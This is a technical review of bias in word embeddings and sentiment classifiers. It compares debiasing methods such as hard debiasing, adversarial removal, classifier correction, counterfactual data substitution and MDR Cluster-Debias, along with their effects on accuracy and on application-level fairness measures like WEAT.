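In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017), the developer Speer built a sentiment classifier by choosing the most ordinary option at every step. Speer took GloVe vectors learned from web pages, trained a logistic model on nine tenths of a well-known list of positive and negative words, and tested it on the rest. The model classified 95.0% of the held-out words correctly. A word's score was the logarithm of the odds that it is positive, and a sentence's score was the average over its words:

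| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

None of these sentences expresses an opinion. Speer had noticed the problem earlier in an analysis of restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

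A score of 2.23 corresponds to a 90% probability of being positive, and −0.47 to 38%. The sentences about names have only four words, so a difference of 2.70 between Emily and Shaniqua means the scores of the two names are 10.8 apart. In a review of 241 words, the average for the IMDB dataset, the same swap would change the score by 0.045, or about one percentage point of probability if the classifier is unsure about the review.

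Speer then scored 153 first names typical of white, black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. Speer measured bias with the F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, and repeated the procedure with word2vec and ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding from Speer's own project. Numberbatch's developers had added a step based on hard debiasing that covers several kinds of prejudice at once.

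| Embedding | Accuracy on held-out words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

A name's group explained 21% of the variation in the names' scores with GloVe and about 7% with Numberbatch, assuming that a similar number of names had vectors. The remaining differences were statistically significant (p = 0.012), and Speer did not consider the problem solved. Like the WEAT effect size, the F-statistic stays the same if all the scores are halved, but Speer also plotted the names on a common scale and saw much smaller differences between them with Numberbatch.

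Because accuracy rose as bias fell, Speer concluded there is no trade-off between the two. But comparing GloVe with Numberbatch can't show that debiasing caused either change. Numberbatch draws on ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that records how words are related, and this could make word sentiment easier to predict with or without debiasing. Numberbatch's April 2017 release was the first to include debiasing, so the previous release would have been a better control than GloVe. The test words may also have differed, since the program drops any word an embedding lacks.

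### Making group words neutral

Hard debiasing weakens the differences between groups, whether or not those differences relate to sentiment. A more direct approach for sentiment analysis is to remove the sentiment from group words and keep the rest of their meaning.

Hube, Idahl and Fetahu (2020), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings from Sentiment Associations in Names*, tried to remove sentiment associations from names in embeddings that they trained on news text. Hube released the text and vectors as *News Data and Embeddings* (2019). A method of this kind requires identifying which words are names, but not which group each name belongs to. If the method succeeds completely, every name has a sentiment score of zero, so scores do not differ between or within groups.

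*Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2020) applies the same idea to words for demographic groups. Adversarial learning trains one model to predict an unwanted property, here the sentiment of a group word, and adjusts the word's vector to make the prediction fail. In *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, a lecture on this work, Nakeshimana gives "American", "Mexican" and "German" as examples. The goal is to move each word to a neutral point between positive and negative words without distorting its meaning.

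Sweeney and Najafian also tested whether the new vectors made complete systems fairer. According to the lecture slides, they used the Equity Evaluation Corpus for sentiment and a similar set of template sentences for toxicity. For the toxicity test, they trained a neural network many times and measured how well it separated toxic from harmless sentences for each group word. Its performance differed a lot between groups with the original embedding. An ideal correction would reduce both these differences and the variation between training runs. Nakeshimana reports better results with the debiased vectors. Sweeney's master's thesis on the same project, *Understanding and mitigating unintended demographic bias in machine learning systems* (2019), also reports substantial improvements in fairness.

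A word can be neutral for one classifier and not for another. Suppose training has made a name's vector perpendicular to the weights θ of one sentiment classifier, so the name scores zero. A movie review classifier will have different weights. Even if their cosine with θ is 0.9, the name can score up to 44% of the maximum for a vector of its length, because √(1 − 0.9²) is about 0.44.

Weights learned from a word list may differ by more than that from weights learned from movie reviews. For example, the list Speer used labels "humorous" positive and "comical" negative, although a reviewer could use either word to praise a comedy.

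Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), found a similar problem when they tried to remove information about writers' demographics from neural networks' internal representations. By the end of training, the adversarial classifier did no better than chance, but a new classifier could still recover some of the information. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, later showed that such a classifier did poorly on new samples and on text from other domains, so the original result probably overstated how much usable information was left. Neither study examined names in word embeddings, but the safest test of a neutral name is still a classifier that wasn't used to make it neutral, ideally one trained on the reviews it will be used for.

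### Correcting the classifier

In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) compared correcting the embedding with correcting the classifier. They trained GloVe vectors on the German Wikipedia and on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties, then trained a linear support vector machine to predict whether a single word is positive or negative.

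To test for bias, they gave the classifier first names typical of nine groups: German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, American, Russian and Arabic. Names carry no sentiment, so each should score zero, but the classifier rated German names as positive and foreign names as negative. It also reproduced the embedding's difference between men and women unchanged.

Both corrections use a sentiment vector s, the difference between the vectors for opposites such as "good" and "bad". The embedding correction removes the component along s from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, just as hard debiasing removes the component along the gender direction.

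The classifier correction leaves the word vectors alone and rotates the decision plane, the boundary between positive and negative words, until the plane is orthogonal to s. The weights are always perpendicular to the decision plane, so they now point along s, and only a word's component along s affects its score. (Making the weights themselves orthogonal to s would do the opposite. The classifier could then no longer use the difference between "good" and "bad".)

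For example, let s be (1, 0), let the learned weights be (3, 2), and let two names have the vectors (0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.1). The scores are:

| Correction | First name | Second name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Embedding: first coordinate of both names set to 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Classifier: weights changed to (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

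In the German experiment, both corrections reduced bias, but correcting the classifier reduced it much more. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues explain that the classifier learns further associations between the vectors, which the embedding correction doesn't take into account. In the example, these associations are in the second coordinate, where the names mostly differ, and the embedding correction leaves that difference in place. The researchers call the usual practice of debiasing only the embedding "insufficient".

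This result depends on how the two names differ. If they differed by (0.4, 0.1), the original gap would be 1.4. The embedding correction would reduce it to 0.2, and the classifier correction only to 1.2. The classifier correction reduces the gap more when most of it comes from directions other than s, as was evidently the case in the German embeddings. Nobody appears to have checked whether this is also the case for movie reviews.

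Correcting the classifier in this way also stops it from using the second coordinate, which training gave a weight of 2 because it helped to separate positive from negative words. A movie review classifier with a single good–bad direction would probably misjudge some of reviewers' more specific praise and criticism.

A milder correction would remove only the part of the weights that responds to the difference between groups. If g is the average difference between two groups of names, scaled to length 1, the new weights are θ − (θ · g) g. Both groups then have the same average score, although individual names can still differ. For any word vector e,

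(θ − (θ · g) g) · e = θ · (e − (e · g) g)

Removing g from the weights therefore has exactly the same effect as removing it from every word in the embedding while keeping the old weights. In practice the two corrections differ because developers usually train a new classifier after debiasing an embedding. The new weights can pick up group differences in directions other than g, whereas no further training follows a correction to the weights of a trained classifier.

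Speer suggests some simpler options. A developer could build a separate model to predict whether a word should have any sentiment, and exclude names and words for groups of people. Someone could also read through the predicted scores and set inappropriate ones to zero. Or the system could count only the words on the original sentiment list. It would then be no more biased than the people who compiled the list, but it would miss many relevant words. The first two options suit a classifier that adds up or averages word scores, but an LSTM has no separate score for a name that a developer could set to zero.

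### Editing the training reviews

Packer and colleagues used a classifier without a pretrained embedding and concluded that the sentiment of names came from the embeddings, not the labelled reviews. Gender words are a harder case because they are much more common. In the reviews that Jentzsch and Turan used for testing, "he" occurs 46,634 times and "she" 26,377 times, so a classifier has many chances to learn a sentiment for them.

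To find out whether this happens, Jentzsch and Turan fine-tuned BERT-type models on three kinds of IMDB text: the original reviews, the same reviews without the gender words on one of three lists, and a mixed set with a male and a female version of every review. The mixed set keeps the sentences complete and balances the genders exactly. Jentzsch and Turan count 63 classifiers, but they trained only 49 separately, because they used one classifier per model for the original reviews and tested it with all three word lists.

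These prediction gaps, in percentage points, were measured with the longest list, which has 341 word pairs. A positive number means the prediction favoured the male version of a review. The averages exclude reviews whose prediction did not change.

| Pretrained model | Original reviews | Gender words removed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| BERT base | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
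| BERT large | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| ALBERT base | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| ALBERT large | 1.37 | −0.32 | 0.34 |

Across all seven models and three word lists, the gap, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.31 points with the original reviews, 0.22 without gender words and 0.11 with the mixed set. ALBERT large accounts for much of this decline. Without it, the averages are 0.17, 0.20 and about 0.1.

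Removing the gender words from the reviews made no difference, on average, to the bias of six of the seven models. If the classifiers had learned their bias from those words, removing them should have eliminated most of it. The result supports Jentzsch and Turan's conclusion that most of the bias came from pretraining.

They saw no clear pattern in the mixed condition either, but it seems to have helped on average. The gap was smaller than with the original reviews in 15 of 21 comparisons. The absolute bias, the average size of the shifts in individual reviews, barely changed. Excluding ALBERT large, it was about 0.45 points in all three conditions. Changing the gender words therefore moved individual predictions about as much as before, but the shifts in favour of men and women came closer to cancelling out. Popović and colleagues had found almost the reverse for religion. Debiasing reduced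 the spread, and there was no clear gap to begin with.

A smaller gap after mixing doesn't mean that the bias came from the reviews. The mixed set gives the male and female versions of a review the same label, so training on it can also counteract associations from pretraining. The same should be true of a linear classifier on a frozen embedding, where mixing can't change the word vectors but tends to penalise weights that separate the two versions. The effect in BERT could also come from the size of the mixed set, which has 50,000 reviews instead of 25,000. With only one classifier per condition, some of the differences are also bound to be chance.

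Bias also differed between pretrained models, which is further evidence that pretraining matters. Averaged over all conditions, absolute bias ranged from 0.28 points for RoBERTa base to 0.95 for ALBERT large, and the large version of each model had more bias than the base version. However, the ALBERT classifiers were the least accurate on average, and less accurate classifiers tended to have more absolute bias (a correlation of −0.48 across the 63 results). Some of ALBERT's large shifts may therefore come from learning the task less well rather than from stronger stereotypes.

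Jentzsch and Turan don't regard removing or mixing gender words as a mature debiasing method, because names and topics also carry information about gender. Swapping words can also produce odd text. Their list turns "feminism" into "masculism", a rare word that might change the predicted sentiment for reasons unrelated to gender.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) compared hard debiasing with the removal of gender words on another task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies. It found that hard debiasing can make a classifier more biased, because it provides "a less noisy channel for communicating gender information". After hard debiasing, neutral words have no component along the gender direction, so any remaining component along it is a clean signal of gender.

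A modified version of the method, which aims to remove all gender information, made the classifier fairer and kept its accuracy high. A clear gender signal might be less useful to a classifier of movie reviews, since gender probably predicts someone's occupation better than it predicts whether a reviewer liked a film. But if the training reviews happen to be harsher on films about women, hard debiasing could make that pattern easier to learn.

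### Deleting names before classification

Jentzsch and Turan removed gender words from the training reviews but not from the reviews they used to measure bias. A developer can also delete group words from each review before running the classifier, so that reviews differing only in those words get the same prediction. Packer and colleagues' remedy of mapping all names to one word does the same for reviews that differ only in names.

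In the invented embedding used earlier, the probability of being positive was 0.73 for "Anna gives a wonderful performance" and 0.79 for the version with "Tom". Removing the name leaves the same four vectors in both sentences. Their average is (0.45, 0.2), which gives a score of 1.15 and a probability of 0.76.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested deleting names with 14 recent text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They first measured how much names affect the vectors, using film plot summaries of fewer than 250 words. For each summary they made 20 versions with random names of people and countries, and compared the vectors. The plot was the same in every version, so the cosine similarity should have been close to 1. The average was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model. They got similar results for summaries of books.

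They then had large language models delete the names of people, places and organisations. To test this, they wrote ten sets of three passages: a starting passage, one with the same meaning but different names, and one with a different meaning but the same names. A good model should rate the passage with the same meaning as more similar to the starting passage. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, Google's Gemini model scored 0.71 and the other 13 models scored between 0.07 and 0.36. With the names deleted, every model scored at least 0.94. The original scores were low partly because they designed the passages to make names misleading.

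A second test used 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated for relevance. The models estimated each summary's quality from its similarity to human-written summaries. Deleting names raised the rank correlation between these estimates and the human ratings for 13 of the 14 models, in one case from 0.245 to 0.327. For the remaining model, the correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322, so names can also carry useful information.

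These tests measured similarity, not sentiment, and used a different kind of embedding from word2vec or GloVe. They show that names can greatly change the vector for a text about a film, but not how much that change would affect a predicted rating. A sentiment classifier could give little weight to the directions in which names differ.

Deleting names also leaves other signs of a person's group. Manchanda and Shivaswamy told the language models to keep words such as "he" and "she", so a review would still reveal an actor's gender. They advise against the method where identity matters, and it sometimes matters in movie reviews. For example, "Another Adam Sandler film" may be praise or a complaint, depending on the reviewer, but it conveys little opinion without the name.

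## What debiasing does to accuracy on movie reviews

After debiasing an embedding, a developer needs to know whether the classifier still tells good reviews from bad ones and whether it treats groups more equally. Accuracy measures only the first. A very accurate classifier can still score every review that mentions a man more favourably, and one that guesses at random has no prediction gap between groups.

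Even removing gender bias completely would hardly change a classifier's accuracy on movie reviews, because the bias found there is small. In Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers, changing the gender words moved predictions by less than two percentage points on average. A shift of one point changes a label only if the prediction was within a point of 50%. If predictions were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, such a shift would change the labels of 1% of reviews, and about half of those changes would correct errors while the rest introduced them.

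Papers on debiasing often report accuracy on movie reviews to check that the method did no damage. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) found no statistically significant change on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and concluded that debiasing does not degrade performance, though this result doesn't rule out a small loss. In *From Prejudice to Parity*, accuracy on the same collection usually rose slightly after debiasing for gender or religion and usually fell slightly after debiasing for race.

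Two studies measured accuracy on full IMDB reviews with debiased static embeddings. One found a small gain and the other a large loss, and neither measured a sentiment gap between groups. Popović and colleagues compared groups but did not report their classifiers' accuracy.

### Counterfactual data substitution

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared hard debiasing with methods that change the training text. They started from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a second copy of the text with 124 pairs of gendered words swapped. "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen" in the copy, so the embedding associates both words with kitchens.

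A refined version of this method doesn't change gendered words that refer to a named person, because otherwise "Elizabeth" could be called "he" and "king". Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can strengthen stereotypes. For example, a passage that calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he" appears twice, with no female counterpart. Copying the text also gives almost every word an even number of occurrences, unlike in natural language.

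Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, avoids the copy, and they combined it with a way of swapping names:

1. Take the 2,500 most common first names of each gender from US Social Security records.
2. Pair each female name with a male name that is about as common and about as specific to one gender. A matching algorithm minimises the total distance between partners.
3. For each document in the training text, decide at random, with a probability of one half, whether to change it.
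4. In the chosen documents, swap all the listed names and gendered words. A program that recognises names keeps ordinary uses of words like "rose" and "mark" unchanged.
5. Train a new embedding on the result.

Both criteria in the second step, frequency and gender, matter. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have. Matching on gender alone could pair James with Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in contexts where James used to appear, and the embedding would represent it as a male name.

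In embeddings of news text, this method lowered the WEAT effect size for mathematics, arts and gender from 1.32 to −0.19, but the effect size for careers, family and names fell only from 1.74 to 1.45. The method also reduced how cleanly words with a strong gender association split into male and female clusters. Cluster purity fell by 58% in the news embedding and 39% in a Wikipedia embedding, compared with 11% and 1% for hard debiasing with added names. But a classifier trained on some of these words could still identify the original gender association of 88.9% of the others in the Wikipedia embedding.

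Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested debiasing on movie reviews using document vectors and a support vector machine. The two-direction version of hard debiasing lowered the error rate significantly for both source texts, but never by more than 1.1%. No other method did better than this one or the methods that swapped names. The researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive".

If the 1.1% gain is in percentage points, it equals at most 110 of the 10,000 test reviews. The paper describes no repeated training runs, so some of the gain could come from chance differences in training.

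Hard debiasing did, however, make the news embedding worse at family analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% for the best hard-debiased version. Classifying sentiment didn't require knowing these relationships, so the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether an embedding has kept the ordinary meanings of words.

### Removing directions without a gender aim

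A small gain in accuracy need not have anything to do with gender. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracted the average word vector from every word and then removed up to four of the directions along which the whole vocabulary varies most. These are the accuracies on the IMDB dataset, in percent:

| Classifier | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
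| Convolutional network | 86.68 | 87.12 | 87.27 | 87.10 |
| LSTM | 81.29 | 82.60 | 79.10 | 81.33 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 82.96 | 83.47 | 81.50 | 82.44 |
| Plain recurrent network | 50.15 | 53.14 | 52.76 | 76.07 |

Apart from the plain recurrent network, the changes range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.2. The gain that Hall Maudslay and colleagues found is well within this range. Mu and Viswanath report the best result from several settings, which probably exaggerates their gains.

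Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, ran a similar test on MR, a dataset of one-sentence movie reviews, using averaged word vectors and logistic regression. Removing the average vector and the five directions along which the vocabulary varies most lowered accuracy from 75.70% to 75.57% with GloVe and from 77.65% to 77.33% with word2vec. Keeping only the middle 100 of GloVe's 300 directions, ranked the same way, still gave 72.98% accuracy. Sentiment information is therefore spread over many directions, and a linear classifier should lose little accuracy if debiasing removes just one of them.

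### The fall in accuracy after MDR Cluster-Debias

Du and Joseph (2020) found a much larger effect in *MDR Cluster-Debias*. They wanted to fix a weakness of hard debiasing, which leaves stereotypically male and female words in separate clusters. Their method rearranges the whole embedding and then removes one direction from it.

The first step, Manifold Dimensionality Retention (MDR), comes from Hasan and Curry (2017), in *Word Re-Embedding via Manifold Dimensionality Retention*. They noticed that embeddings tend to overestimate the similarity of unrelated words. In one GloVe embedding, "shore" and "woodland" had a cosine of 0.36, while "physics" and "proton" had only 0.33, although people consider the second pair much more similar. MDR assumes that an embedding is reliable only over short distances, and builds a new one from local neighbourhoods:

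1. Sort the vocabulary by frequency and take a window of words. Du and Joseph used 1,000 words, starting at rank 5,000.
2. Express each word in the window as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours there.
3. Find new positions for the window words at which the same weights still reproduce each word as closely as possible.
4. Express any other word x as a weighted sum of its neighbours in the window, then apply those weights to the neighbours' new positions.

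If Xⱼ and Yⱼ are the old and new vectors of the neighbours and wⱼ the weights, the last step is

x ≈ Σ wⱼ Xⱼ, y = Σ wⱼ Yⱼ

where y is the new vector. Each vector still has 300 numbers, but all of them have changed.

The second step, Cluster-Debias, uses the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" to find the 1,000 most male and the 1,000 most female words. It computes the first principal component of these 2,000 words' vectors and removes it from the vector of every word in the vocabulary. Hard debiasing also removes one direction, but computes it from ten chosen pairs of words.

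Du and Joseph applied the method to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and used them in an LSTM. Accuracy on the IMDB dataset fell from 80.9% to 68.5%, so the classifier made 65% more errors. The confidence interval for the lower figure is 68.2% to 68.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They found similar accuracy with the original and debiased embeddings when they used Kim's convolutional network on the MR dataset.

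They suggest that debiasing along a dimension such as gender may have important effects on applications. But their experiment can't show that removing gender information caused the loss, because they give no IMDB accuracy for MDR alone or for Cluster-Debias alone.

MDR is the more likely cause, since it changes every vector in every direction. Hasan and Curry had tested it only on word similarity. *Manifold Learning-based Word Representation Refinement Incorporating Global and Local Information* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) criticises it because the weights depend heavily on which neighbours it uses. The window also leaves out the 5,000 most common words, which surely include "good" and "bad", so MDR has to rebuild their vectors from those of rarer words. Du and Joseph's word similarity tests did not reveal a problem, since the average correlation with human ratings rose from 56.2 to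 60.2.

The vectors may also have kept their sentiment information but become harder for the LSTM to learn from. Such effects can be large. Mu and Viswanath's plain recurrent network did little better than guessing with the original GloVe vectors but reached 76% after the vectors were processed. The processing only removed information, so the 23-point gain must come from easier training. MDR could make training harder, for example by making the vectors much shorter, because its underlying algorithm sets their overall scale by convention.

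The MR result fits this explanation but doesn't settle the question. Du and Joseph changed the length of the reviews and the type of classifier, and they don't specify whether the word vectors were frozen. If Kim's network could adjust the vectors during training, it could have repaired some of the damage. A better test would be to train the same classifiers on IMDB reviews with the original embedding, with each step applied alone, and with both steps applied together, after scaling each embedding's vectors to the same average length.

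### Fairness on a different task

Du and Joseph did measure application bias, but in coreference resolution, where a system decides which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. Half follow stereotypes, as when "she" refers to a secretary, and half go against them. The stereotype gap is the difference between the two halves in F1, a score that combines missed and false links.

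The table compares this gap with two measures of embedding bias. Both show how often an algorithm correctly separates stereotypically male words from stereotypically female ones. One sorts the words into two clusters, and the other uses a trained classifier. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Embedding | Clustering | Trained classifier | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 99.9% | 99% | 20.54 |
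| Hard debiasing | 92.5% | 89% | 14.42 |
| Cluster-Debias alone | 53% | 80% | 18.44 |
| MDR alone | 100% | 99% | 17.88 |
| MDR and hard debiasing | 91.5% | 86% | 13.60 |
| MDR and Cluster-Debias | 55.6% | 51.8% | 13.93 |

MDR Cluster-Debias almost completely hid the words' gender from both algorithms, while hard debiasing left it easy to detect. Yet the stereotype gap was only half a point smaller with MDR Cluster-Debias than with hard debiasing. MDR alone did not lower either measure of embedding bias but still reduced the gap by 2.7 points, slightly more than Cluster-Debias alone. Du and Joseph give one figure per embedding, so differences this small could be due to chance. They conclude that word embeddings encode gender bias in other ways that these measures miss, and they encourage researchers to develop more tests on applications.

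Performance on ordinary coreference data fell only slightly, from 72.49 to 72.01. The same embedding can therefore work well in one system and badly in another, so a developer has to test accuracy on the intended task.

### When a group direction carries sentiment

Removing a group direction also removes sentiment information if the two overlap. Let m be the average vector of positive reviews minus the average vector of negative ones, and let c be the cosine between m and the group direction g. Suppose that reviews vary around these averages by the same amount in every direction, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best linear classifier then has an accuracy of

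Φ(‖m‖ / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Projecting out g multiplies the length of m by √(1 − c²). If accuracy starts at 80.9%, as in Du and Joseph's experiment, it changes as follows:

| Cosine c | Accuracy after removing g |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |

Accuracy would fall to 68.5% only if c were 0.83, which would make the gender direction almost a sentiment direction. These figures are only a rough guide, because an LSTM is not a linear classifier and real reviews vary more in some directions than in others. But they are another reason to doubt that removing one gender direction caused the whole loss.

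If reviewers are harsher on films about women, the gender and sentiment directions overlap, and a classifier that can't use gender makes more errors. In this case the lost accuracy came from the bias, so some loss is a sign that debiasing worked. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) predicted lower accuracy on SST-2 for this reason, citing Kiritchenko and Mohammad, whose study tested systems built for tweets, not movie reviews. After debiasing, accuracy on SST-2 and a grammar test mostly fell by 1 to 3%, but for ELMo, an early model that computes word vectors from context, SST-2 accuracy rose from 89.6% to 90.0%.

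Overlap can also come from opinion words that happen to have a gender association. Critics might call romances "charming" and war films "gripping". Both words are praise, but they may lie on opposite sides of the gender direction. Neutralising them removes a difference that the classifier might have used to judge each kind of film. Cluster-Debias carries a further risk because it doesn't check that the direction it removes, the one along which its 2,000 words vary most, separates male from female words.

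Debiasing may reduce accuracy more on other tasks than on sentiment analysis. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025), hard debiasing lowered a topic classifier's accuracy from 94.9% to 85.5%. Accuracy fell for politics and science but rose for entertainment and sports. Such topics may be more closely linked to gender than praise and criticism are.

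*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a method called SPLICE to avoid the loss. SPLICE removes a concept such as gender but exactly preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels. Suppose gender lies along (1, 0) and sentiment along (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary projection would move a sentiment word at (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). SPLICE instead moves each vector parallel to the gender direction until it reaches the sentiment direction. The sentiment word therefore stays where it is, and two words that differ only in gender end up at the same point.

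This can't work if the two directions are identical. It also requires labelled data, so a developer would need a separate version of the embedding for each task. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLICE did better than earlier methods on occupation and coreference benchmarks, but those results don't show how it would perform on movie reviews.

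## Whether a lower embedding score predicts fairer predictions

On IMDB reviews, the debiasing methods that lowered WEAT most did not reduce prediction spread most. But that comparison covers only one pair of religions and a few embeddings. Researchers have run larger tests on hate speech detection, coreference resolution and occupation prediction.

Most of these tests measured application bias as a performance gap, which is the difference in error rates between two sets of texts, such as tweets that attack men and tweets that attack women. The movie review experiments used a swap test, which changes only the group word in a review. The two sets of tweets differ in many ways besides the group word, so debiasing could remove the effect of a swap and still leave a performance gap.

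### What debiasing leaves in the vectors

Debiasing can bring a word's gender score to zero without changing its neighbours much. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for hard debiasing and for gender-neutral GloVe, which trains new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which a developer can then drop. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, like "mother", and ranked the rest by their component along the difference between "he" and "she" in the original embedding. Then they tested whether they could still tell from a word's debiased vector which end of the ranking it came from.

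| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Trained classifier, 4,000 words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of original bias with share of male neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The clustering algorithm had no information about gender. The classifier learned from 1,000 strongly gendered words and had to generalise to 4,000 others.

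Hard debiasing changes the similarity between words very little. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their inner product by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, their cosine is 0.41 / 0.91, or 0.45. For two words with a component of 0.08, the average for occupation words in word2vec, the cosine changes by less than 0.01. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

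Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is more likely to come from these links between implicitly gendered words than from links with "he" and "she". In movie reviews, a classifier might learn from harsh reviews of romantic comedies to treat words like "sassy" as negative, and then give lower scores to other reviews that use similar words. A swap test would miss this if the review contains no group words to swap.

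Their results show that gender information is available to a classifier, but a sentiment classifier would use it only if gender helped to predict the labels. The words they tested also differ in topic. The most female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male words included "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm can separate these by topic alone, and a debiasing method that prevented this would have to erase much of what the words mean. Hiding the clusters also doesn't guarantee fairness. Du and Joseph's method hid them almost completely, yet its stereotype gap in coreference resolution was only slightly smaller than hard debiasing's.

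### Debiasing and overbiasing

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested directly whether WEAT predicts application bias. To get a wide range of scores, they made some embeddings less biased and others deliberately more biased:

1. Train a word2vec or fastText embedding, on Wikipedia for coreference and on tweets for hate speech.
2. Reduce or increase its bias and measure WEAT.
3. Train a system on the frozen vectors.
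4. Measure how the system's precision and recall differ between groups. For hate speech, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.
5. Repeat this for many embeddings and compute the correlation between WEAT and the gaps.

The experiments used two methods to change the bias in the word embeddings. Dataset balancing removes some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", before training. Attract-Repel edits the word vectors after training, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". Running either method in reverse adds bias.

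They left out hard debiasing because it doesn't change a word's clusters of neighbours, so they expected it to lower the WEAT score without affecting applications. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about hard debiasing. They also didn't test SoftWEAT or Conceptor debiasing.

No correlation held across all conditions:

| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive | None |
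| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

They put the one positive result in Spanish down to noise, since they had fewer embeddings to compare in that language.

The overall result for English hate speech detection hid two opposite trends. WEAT and the recall gap rose together across embeddings changed with Attract-Repel, but with dataset balancing, one rose as the other fell. A drop in WEAT alone therefore didn't indicate whether the gap had risen or fallen.

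The gap also depended on the embedding algorithm. Classifiers using unmodified fastText embeddings were 10 points more precise on tweets about men than on tweets about women, while those using unmodified word2vec embeddings were 4 points less precise. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText is harder to debias because it builds each vector from parts of words. The vector for "childish" includes those for "child" and "ish", so changing one word's contexts affects the vectors of many other words. They advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

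The hate speech classifier was the convolutional network that Kim had tested on movie review sentences, again with frozen vectors, so its design also suits movie review sentiment analysis. The tasks are less similar, because hateful tweets often attack a group, so a word naming the group is relevant evidence, whereas an actor's gender is not evidence of whether a reviewer liked the film.

The performance gap also includes differences that no embedding could remove. In Spanish, the classifiers recognised hate speech against women much better than hate speech against migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that the tweets about women contained clearer markers, such as specific slurs. A weak correlation with WEAT is less surprising if much of the gap comes from such differences.

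### Measuring the same bias twice

Katô and Miyao objected that WEAT and the application measures had mostly measured different biases. One WEAT test, for example, compares mathematics and arts words, while the coreference test, WinoBias, is about jobs. An embedding could link women with literature without linking them with secretarial work, so a low correlation between the two measures might only reflect the words each test used.

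They took new word lists from the application datasets. For WinoBias, the target words were its stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute words were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more common a word is under one label than overall:

PMI(l, w) = log₂ (θₗ,w / Σ μₖ θₖ,w)

Here θₗ,w is the share of word w among all words in tweets with label l, μₖ is the share of tweets with label k, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose a fifth of tweets are hateful, and a word makes up 0.4% of the words in those tweets and 0.1% of the words in the rest. Its weighted average share is 0.16%, so its PMI with the hateful label is log₂(0.4/0.16), or about 1.32.

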